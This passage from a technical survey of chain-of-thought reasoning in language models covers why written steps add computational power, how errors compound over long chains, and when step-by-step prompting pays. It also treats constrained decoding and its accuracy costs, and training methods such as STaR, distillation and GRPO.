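On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored only slightly higher overall than chain-of-thought prompting (62.4% against 60.9%). It was six percentage points better on problems with five or more steps and two points worse on problems with two. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the problems it had failed if a person split them into subproblems. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the subproblems, and a prompt that teaches a model to do this for word problems does not carry over to common-sense questions, for example.

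### Why written steps can help

The transformer, the network behind nearly all large language models, does a fixed amount of computation per token because each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before producing the next token. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack.

Suppose a model is given a row of five cups and a long list of swaps, and is asked for the final order. To answer immediately, it must combine all the swaps in one pass through its fixed stack of layers. If it writes the order after each swap, it needs to apply only one swap per pass.

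*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. The paper analyses transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits in each stored value, as the input length $n$ grows. Without steps, these transformers can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve. With $T$ steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve, if the length of the vector representing each token grows in proportion to $\log n$. Tracking the cups through arbitrarily many swaps is outside AC⁰, but transformers can do it with a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps.

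The number of steps matters a good deal. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), the central result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

where $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps. The left side means that $t(n)$ steps are enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, for $t(n)$ steps of its own. The right side limits what the transformer can do to what a machine with $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory can do. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains little. Steps in proportion to the input length allow it to follow any process with a fixed number of states, like the 120 possible orders of the cups. With polynomially many steps,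 transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These theorems rest on idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's left-hand inclusion requires attention that is spread evenly over some tokens and is zero on the rest, a mask that hides the current token from itself, and slightly altered normalisation. Their transformers' numerical precision also grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. In Li and colleagues' construction, the vectors grow with the input, so the result is about a family of transformers, one for each input length. The claim that steps add power to Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers also depends on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

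The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, including a version of the cups problem. The models needed only a few layers when they worked in steps, but otherwise they needed many layers or failed. The exception was addition modulo a number, which is easy to do in parallel and did not need steps.

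Wei and colleagues' control experiments fit this account. When the prompt led the model to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy stayed near the baseline. Dots use extra computation but carry no intermediate result back to the model's first layer. Reasoning written after the answer did not help either. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is hard.

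### Why steps can hurt

Every written step is also a chance to go wrong. Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. Then the chance that $n$ steps all succeed is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^n$$

At $p = 0.98$ this is about 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50.

A longer chain can still be more accurate, because $p$ depends on the size of the steps. If a model gets 17 × 24 right 60% of the time in one step, but gets each of three smaller steps right 98% of the time, using the three steps raises its accuracy to 94%. Splitting each of those steps in two would help only if the model got each of the resulting steps right more than 99% of the time.

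*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) formally states the assumptions that steps fail independently and that the answer is right if and only if every step is right. Real reasoning chains violate both assumptions.

Errors in reasoning chains cluster. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The chance of a flawless chain depends only on the error rate while every step so far is right, so clustering does not push it below $p^n$. At a constant 3.1%, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is $0.969^{50}$, or about 21%. Clustering does make it harder to recover from a mistake, because a wrong result stays in the context and later steps build on it.

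Models do recover, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces $p^n$ with a more general product,

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the chance that the run fails for good at step $t$, given that it has not done so already. A mistake that the model repairs does not count as failure, so better recovery means a lower $\lambda_t$.

Some steps are also riskier than others. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors concentrate at a few decision points, and cite measurements in which only 5–10% of tokens really depended on distant context. If five steps out of 50 each carry a 2% risk of error and the rest are safe, the chance of success is about 90%, compared with 36% if all 50 carry that risk.

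*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares the formula's predictions with actual results, but on software tasks rather than written reasoning. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of twenty segments, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because a chain could pass without passing every intermediate check. The formula is best used as a warning about long chains of equally risky, unchecked steps, since its forecasts can be far too low.

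### When asking for steps pays

The broadest evidence on prompts is from before models commonly reasoned by default. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Asking for steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same division. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, questions with an equals sign in the question or the response accounted for as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning in steps. This fits the theory, because recalling a fact involves little serial work. The steps mostly helped models carry out calculations, and passing the model's plan to a symbolic solver worked better still.

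Later studies found smaller gains from the prompt itself. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. The last column gives the best score with worked examples from the dataset, across every number of examples and method of reading the answer.

| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
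|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The sentence still added 14 points for Llama, which sometimes gave an answer first and then tried to justify it. The other two models usually wrote steps anyway and gained about two points. Worked examples made both of them worse. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to the model having to imitate the examples' style and format as well as solve the problem. Examples the model wrote itself did much less harm, which supports their explanation.

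#### A direct answer may not be direct

These gains are differences between two prompts, and a model may write out its reasoning under both. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found nothing to prevent this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. They obtained direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the start of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens.

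The difference was large. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting on competition mathematics when compared with its requested answers, and 16.0 when compared with its forced ones. It had written long answers to 79% of the questions despite the request. A rough correction multiplies the forced gain by the share of short answers:

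$$16.0 \times (1 - 0.79) \approx 3.4$$

which is close to the 2.7 observed. Most of the benefit of steps was already in the "direct" score.

The forced comparison estimates how much written steps contribute to accuracy. The requested comparison measures how much a user gains by changing the instruction, which was not much for Qwen4-Max. Sprague and colleagues checked that answers came early in the output under their direct prompts. For many older results, it is hard to know whether the answers came early.

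The correction worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Answers on HotpotQA are often long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Reasoning in steps also added little on that benchmark, with a median gain of 0.7 points.

#### Models with a reasoning mode

Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. In models that still have the option, researchers can compare performance with reasoning on and off. This comparison tests trained reasoning rather than the effect of a prompt, but it shows which tasks benefit from reasoning in steps.

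The pattern is less clear than it was in 2024. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), reasoning added 7 to 12 points for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B when they sorted astronomical observations into five classes, a task that involves little symbolic work. However, *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning had little or negative effect on visual perception tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested operations on single characters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, which already scored near the maximum on several tasks. It is still reasonable to assume at first that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics, but a strong model may gain on other tasks too.

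### When a short budget beats a long one

The length of the reasoning can also be limited. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, gave three small models 200 tasks that required them to choose a software function from two to four options and fill in its arguments. The prompt asked the model to think step by step within a set token limit. A program stopped the reasoning at that limit and then asked for the function call.

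| Reasoning tokens allowed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

Without reasoning, the smallest model chose the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of tasks. With 32 tokens of reasoning, it did so in 1.5%, apparently because it could name the right operation before choosing a function. With 256 tokens, it chose the wrong function from the list in 28.0% of tasks and called a function that was not on the list in another 18.0%. A prompt that made the model start its reasoning with a function name matched the accuracy of the 32-token budget and eliminated calls to unlisted functions.

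Qi attributes the decline to a loss of reasoning quality, not to forcing the models to continue, because the two Qwen models never stopped before the limit at any budget. But a model that never stops may have finished its useful reasoning and then run on into unrelated text. In one weather task, the smallest model called "photosynthesis.process", which looks more like a fragment of another exercise than the result of reasoning too long about the task. Phi-3-mini ended its reasoning early in 68% of tasks at the 256-token limit, and its accuracy stayed far above its direct score.

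The experiment is good evidence against giving small models a large fixed budget for a simple choice. It provides little evidence about models trained to reason, which Qi did not test. More generally, Chen and colleagues cite some studies in which accuracy rises with trace length up to a threshold and then falls, and others that find no clear relation between the two.

### Deciding whether to ask

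If a model already produces a reasoning trace, asking for steps is unlikely to add much, and worked examples may interfere. The user then has to decide how much reasoning to request. If the model doesn't produce a trace, asking for steps is worth trying first on calculation, logic and tasks that require tracking a changing state. For recall or recognition, a direct answer is the sensible default.

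A small test on one's own questions is more reliable than either rule. Run the same questions with and without the request, and count $b$, the answers that are right only with steps, and $c$, those that are right only without. McNemar's test, which Qi also uses, asks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if reasoning in steps made no difference. In Qi's test of the smallest model, 32 tokens of reasoning made 60 answers right and 20 wrong, which gives a value of 20. Counts of 18 and 12 would give only 1.2, too little to justify the extra tokens.

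Before trusting the comparison, it helps to check how long the "direct" answers are. On mathematics, Ariel and colleagues found that 50 questions were enough to estimate how often a model writes at length when told not to. The baseline should also match how the model will run in practice. They simulated a team that would request direct answers in practice but chose which models should reason by their gains over forced answers. This team lost an extra 13 points per chosen model on competition mathematics.

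The clearest sign of harm is $c$, the answers that reasoning in steps made wrong. Average accuracy can hide them. In Qi's test, accuracy rose by 20 points even though steps spoiled 20 answers. Reading the traces for a few of these answers usually shows what went wrong. The model may reach the right answer and then abandon it, continue after it has finished, or give its answer before the steps, too early for them to help. If accuracy falls as the token limit rises, the limit is too high for the task.

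Some apparent harm comes only from how a program extracts the answer. In Pushkin and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one worked example scored 3.0% when the program searched for the dataset's answer format and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model for its final number.

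## Choosing and enforcing the form of the steps

A prompt can get a model to write out its steps, but it doesn't determine their form. The steps can be sentences, program code, or vectors that never become text. A developer can enforce a form by controlling which tokens the model may write.

### Words, programs and hidden vectors

Ordinary language is the default form for the steps. It needs no preparation, suits any subject and leaves a record that people can read. Its main weakness is calculation, where a model can easily make slips like 340 + 68 = 398.

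In program-aided reasoning, the model writes its steps as code and an interpreter runs them. For the pencil problem in the previous section, it might write:

```
pencils = 17 * 24
left = pencils - 58
print(left)
```

The interpreter prints 350. The model must still work out what to multiply and subtract, but it can't make an arithmetic mistake. The interpreter's output can also serve as feedback, though here it only replaces the model's own calculation. Gao and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *PAL* with OpenAI's Codex model. On GSM8K, accuracy was 65.6% with steps in words and 72.0% with code. When the problems used much larger numbers, accuracy fell to 23.1% with words and 61.2% with code.

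Logic allows the same division of labour. The model translates statements into formulas, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. The translation is then the hard part, since a misplaced bracket can make a formula useless. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English. When the models wrote freely, only 54% to 71% of their translations were valid input for the prover.

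Reasoning steps don't have to be text. Before a model picks a token, its last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, from which it calculates the probability of each possible token. Normally only the chosen token goes back in as input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds the vector itself back in for a few steps before the model returns to words. The vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it does when it writes a token.

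In a method called Coconut, Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on written chains and gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. On ProsQA, which requires a search through a web of invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written steps. On GSM8K, Coconut did worse than written steps, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%.

Recurrent depth is another way to reason without text. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of layers several times before producing each token. This allows more sequential computation than a fixed stack of layers does, and the user can choose the number of repetitions. Both methods need special training, so someone who can only prompt an existing model can't use them. They also produce no written steps, so a user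 can't find the step that went wrong, and none of the labelling schemes described earlier would apply.

### Finding steps without asking for them

A model may answer at once even though a worked solution is among its more probable responses. Chain-of-thought decoding, from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024), looks for that solution without a special prompt:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens, not just the top one.
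2. Continue from each by always choosing the most probable next token, which gives ten complete responses.
3. Measure how confident the model is in the answer at the end of each response.
4. Return the most confident answer, or add up the confidence of responses that agree and return the answer with the highest total.

The measure of confidence is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the answer:

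$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|} \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \big( p(x_t^1) - p(x_t^2) \big)$$

Suppose a model's most probable first token for 17 × 24 is "398", with a probability of 0.40 against 0.35 for the runner-up, a gap of 0.05. A less probable response begins with "We", splits the product and reaches "408" with a probability of 0.95 against 0.02 for the runner-up, a gap of 0.93. The method returns 408 because its gap is larger.

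On the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident of the ten responses contained written steps 88% of the time. The method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a model without instruction training, from 9.9% to 25.1%. This suggests that prompts for step-by-step reasoning partly bring out an ability the model already has. The method requires ten responses per question and access to the model's probabilities, and it helps less when a model already writes steps by default.

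### Forbidding tokens

Chain-of-thought decoding leaves the probabilities as they are. Structured decoding changes them, usually because another program has to read the output. A common target is JSON, a text format with named fields inside braces, such as {"answer": "408"}. A grammar or schema defines which outputs are valid. At each position, the decoder works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero (the mask), and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write this as

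$$q(z_t \mid h_t) = \frac{\pi(z_t \mid h_t)\,\mathbf{1}[z_t \in A(h_t)]}{\alpha(h_t)}, \qquad \alpha(h_t) = \sum_{a \in A(h_t)} \pi(a \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the text so far, $\pi$ is the model's own distribution, $A(h_t)$ is the set of permitted tokens and $\alpha$ is their total probability.

Suppose the output must begin with "{", and the model gives that token a probability of only 0.1 because it would rather begin "The answer is". Rescaling turns 0.1 into 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, so the token becomes certain. The size of the change, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, is

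$$-\ln \alpha = -\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm. If the permitted tokens already had a probability of 0.99, the negative log of that probability would be 0.01 nats.

These reductions in log-probability add up over the output. Three forced tokens with a probability of 0.1 each lower it by 6.9 nats in total. The model would have written that opening by itself only once in a thousand times, yet everything it writes next builds on it.

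The mask can also change which valid output is most likely. Suppose a valid output must begin with either A, which has a probability of 0.5, or B, which has a probability of 0.3. Each has only one valid ending, with a probability of 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Without the mask, the model would write the valid A output 5% of the time and the valid B output 27% of the time. With the mask, it writes the A output 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5% of the time, because the mask checks only that a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it.

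### Reasoning first, format second

A format may also leave no room for steps. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a grammar permits only finitely many outputs, such as "yes" and "no", a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of constant depth can solve these problems with gates that count their inputs. The class probably excludes deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The limit disappears if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer. The theorem doesn't cover a JSON schema with a free-text field for steps, because such a field allows infinitely many outputs.

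The CRANE method applies the mask only where the format matters. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker, such as "<<", and the mask then applies until the closing marker. On word problems with variables in place of numbers, nine models gained between 2 and 10 points over unconstrained steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 29% to 38%. It also scored 29% with the mask on throughout, but those outputs averaged 27 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

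Applying the grammar mask to the whole output can still help when an invalid output is worthless. On FOLIO, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 32.0% to 39.4% because far more of its formulas were valid, though CRANE reached 46.3%. The grammar allowed comments, so the model could still reason in them.

Reddy and colleagues proposed Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding in March 2026. The method uses two calls. In the first, the model solves the problem in any form. In the second, it receives the problem and its draft, and writes the final output under the mask. The draft makes the permitted tokens more likely, so the mask changes the probabilities less. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average probability of the permitted tokens on Math500 rose from 0.46 to 0.82. Its accuracy on GSM8K under strict JSON, where an answer had to be both correct and valid, rose from 15.24% to 39.04%. The accuracy of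 a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86.4% to 95.2%.

The second call mostly copies the draft's answer, and not very reliably. Depending on the model, it kept 73% to 84% of correct drafts correct and repaired at most 3.3% of wrong ones. If the format is as simple as one answer field, ordinary code that extracts the answer from the draft may well do better.

Part of the gain also comes from extra length. With total tokens held equal at 600, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on Math500, compared with 23 without that limit. The second call added little time when the researchers ran questions in batches, about 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

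### The mask or the request

Researchers disagree about why enforced formats lower accuracy. Masking the tokens that would break the format could be the cause, or just asking for JSON could make the model write shorter or worse reasoning.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute the loss of accuracy mostly to the request for a format. They tested six models with public weights on three reasoning benchmarks and four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to the mask instead. The table gives their results on Math500. The first two columns count every correct answer, and the third counts only correct answers in valid JSON.

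| Model size | No format requested | JSON requested | JSON requested, must be valid | With mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

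The request alone lowers scores by at most 5.2 points, and the mask lowers them by a further 9 to 28. But when the JSON has to be valid, as in the third column, models do about as well with the mask as without it. This is because many of the correct answers in the second column came in a form that a program expecting JSON would have rejected. The mask is therefore a significant drawback only for someone who could have accepted those answers.

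The effect of enforcing a format also depends on the model. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML with a mask, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano scored 59 points lower on competition mathematics than with free answers, while the older GPT-5-nano lost less than two points. The two studies had no models in common, which may explain part of their disagreement.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a paper from October, argue that a mask cannot hurt if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Their proof is short. The mask divides the probability of a valid correct answer $Y^*$ by the permitted share at each position, and no share exceeds 1:

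$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t \alpha_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

The example with A and B fits this result. If B is correct, the mask raises its chance from 27% to 37.5%, even though A becomes more likely than B. The proof is compatible with the account of distortion because it counts every invalid output as wrong. It also treats the reasoning as fixed, so it can't show that a mask over the reasoning is harmless.

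The experiments use the same strict rule, which makes some gains look very large. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON and 86.7% when the format was enforced. Without enforcement, only 0.2% of its outputs passed the format check, which rejected even correct JSON if it was inside a Markdown code block.

The paper's most useful contribution is its division of constraints into three types:

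- **Format constraints** fix only the layout. They help when a model often breaks the format, and otherwise do little.
- **Validity constraints** add something already known about the answer. In the task of joining the last letters of four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. One model listed o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint recovered "oyaa". Llama3-8B gained 17.4 points from this type.
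- **Reasoning constraints** fix part of the reasoning, such as a compulsory "Let's think step by step" at the start. They usually helped, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026 by 6.6 points.

The proof also helps interpret a puzzling result in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026). Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. With a prompt alone, all 200 of its outputs were valid and 91.5% were correct. With a mask, all were again valid but only 48.0% were correct, mostly because of wrong durations, such as 180 minutes when the user had asked for 30. If the mask had blocked only what the validity check rejected, it should have changed almost nothing. It probably also blocked something harmless, such as a different order of fields, or the two runs differed in some other way. In either case, the result is a good reason to measure validity and correctness separately.

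#### Stronger models

Lee and colleagues found that three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better on competition mathematics with JSON than without. But Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that asking for a format lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5% on 100 of the hardest problems from a similar benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%.

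Fan's schema was much more elaborate, with required fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Haiku lost only 8 points with a prose prompt that asked for the same content. Much of the remaining loss came from responses that hit the token limit. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan raised the limit enough to prevent this.

Fan's explanation for the pattern is that a model with little spare capacity can't reason and format at once. This is plausible but hard to use for prediction, because Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy before the format was added. A developer would have to test the model with the schema it will use.

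The studies agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. In Lee and colleagues' study, using a second call for formatting significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two. When Fan let the models reason before writing JSON, Haiku recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. A model's built-in reasoning mode can also help and needs only one call, but it is less consistent. It improved results in 43 of Lee and colleagues' comparisons and worsened them in 11. The worst choice for a hard problem is a forced function call that leaves no room for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on Fan's problems when it could reason freely and 10% when it had to answer through such a call.

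### Constraining the reflection

The same technique can force a model's feedback into a set form. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, April 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA. After a wrong attempt, the model diagnosed its mistake and tried again, up to five attempts in all. It wrote the diagnosis freely in one version, while in the other a mask made it choose one of five error types and add a rule for correcting the error. An evaluator with the reference answers identified wrong attempts for the model, so this was not intrinsic self-correction.

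On 100 questions, accuracy was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with constrained ones. The constrained version got 23 questions wrong that the free version got right, and 11 right that the free version got wrong. These counts compare two methods, so they are not the harm and recovery rates of revision. Zhou reports a p-value of .059 from McNemar's test, just above the usual significance threshold of .05.

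That result could easily have fallen on the other side. Zhou's figure includes a correction for small samples, which gives a test value of 3.56. The simpler formula in the previous section gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(23 - 11)^2}{23 + 11} \approx 4.2$$

which is just above the threshold of 3.84. If two of the spoiled answers had been repaired ones instead, the value would have been 1.9. A rough 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1 to 23 points, so the constraint could be almost harmless or very damaging.

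The choice of questions adds to the doubt. Zhou picked 55 questions that the free version had solved on its second to fifth attempt and 45 that it had failed. A rerun of the same method would also fail some of the 55 and solve some of the 45. The free version's reported accuracy was 50%, not 55%, which suggests that some answers or the scoring changed.

The list of errors may also have hurt the results more than the mask did. The model chose "formatting mismatch" in 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis until its attempts ran out. The diagnosis was sometimes right, as when the evaluator rejected "Three" because the reference answer was "three centuries". The constrained version fixed this, while the free version repeated its answer. A list without that option, or a more lenient evaluator, might have produced a different result.

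Even with those problems fixed, 100 questions would be too few. If the true loss were 12 points and about a third of the answers changed, as here, a study would need roughly 180 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

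## Training a model to reason in longer chains

Unlike prompts and masks, training changes a model's weights, so that the model writes longer chains of reasoning without special instructions. A model can learn from its own successful attempts, from a stronger model's traces, or from rewards for correct answers.

### Learning from successful attempts

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, start with questions that have known answers but no worked solutions. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a loop:

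1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the attempts that reach the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If the new attempt reaches the answer, keep it and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

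For 17 × 24, an attempt that ends in the correct answer, 408, goes into the training set, and one that ends in 398 does not. Step 3 includes hints because the model would otherwise learn nothing from questions it can't yet solve.

The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA it scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. A version of GPT-3 thirty times larger than GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, STaR raised accuracy from 3.1% to only 10.7%, and the hints contributed little of that gain.

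The weak point is step 2, which checks the answer but not the reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. Suppose a model works out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It will guess another 12% correctly, so in 12 of every 52 kept attempts (23%), the reasoning did not lead to the answer. With yes-or-no questions, the share would be 43%. Zelikman and colleagues found kept attempts that only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. Sampling more varied attempts made this worse, because more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The loop also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and GPT-2 was too weak to start it even on addition.

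### Imitating a stronger model

Distillation avoids that requirement because the solutions come from another model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one large set of traces in detail. The developers sampled several responses per question from a partly trained version of R1, kept the correct ones, and discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. The developers then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the set for two or three passes.

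Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, instead fine-tuned models on carefully selected sets of about a thousand examples or fewer. The rationale is that a model already knows a lot of mathematics from its original training and only has to learn how to use it in a long trace.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested training sets of sizes in between. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (from 5 problems to 17). Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well as updating all of them. Using more traces, up to 64,000, continued to help. The smallest sets had about 4,000 traces, so the results support the idea behind s1 and LIMO but don't show that a thousand examples are enough.

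A small set of traces is unlikely to help a weak student much. A fine-tuned model was usually about as accurate as the original when the original was credited with the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely helped it. Sampling a student several times per question before collecting traces can therefore help show whether fine-tuning is likely to work. Distillation can also damage other abilities. The 32-billion-parameter student's score on school mathematics in several languages fell from 42.3% to between 30% and 39%, depending on the traces and the type of fine-tuning.

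### What the traces must contain

Li and colleagues also tested which features of the training traces matter. They altered 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and fine-tuned the same student model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
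| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, only the final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper gives 56.7% for the original student, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

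Training on traces with wrong answers or false arithmetic did little harm, but breaking the connection between steps removed nearly all the benefit, or more than all of it. After training on shuffled traces, the student began over 92% of its responses with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Deleting steps also shortens the traces, which could explain some of the loss. Replacing steps roughly preserves the length, so the result of replacing them is better evidence that order and connection matter.

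"Structure, not content" is still too strong a summary, because the student could hardly solve anything when every digit was random. The small differences are also unreliable. Removing 20% of the reflective words lowered accuracy more than removing all of them, which is hard to explain unless chance shifts these averages by a few points. The student could also already do arithmetic, so false sums in the traces may have harmed it much less than they would harm a model that is still learning to add.

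Correct training data is not enough to improve a model's reasoning. Training on short textbook-style solutions lowered the student model's AIME score from 16.7% to 13.3%. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on program-verified logic proofs, which show the finished argument but not how to find it, cut its average on eight other benchmarks from 49.4% to 24.1%.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

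In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the simplest form of this procedure, used to train R1-Zero without any example solutions. The developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text, and gave it a template with instructions to reason before answering. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, and a program rewarded correct answers and use of the required format.

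The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If the $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

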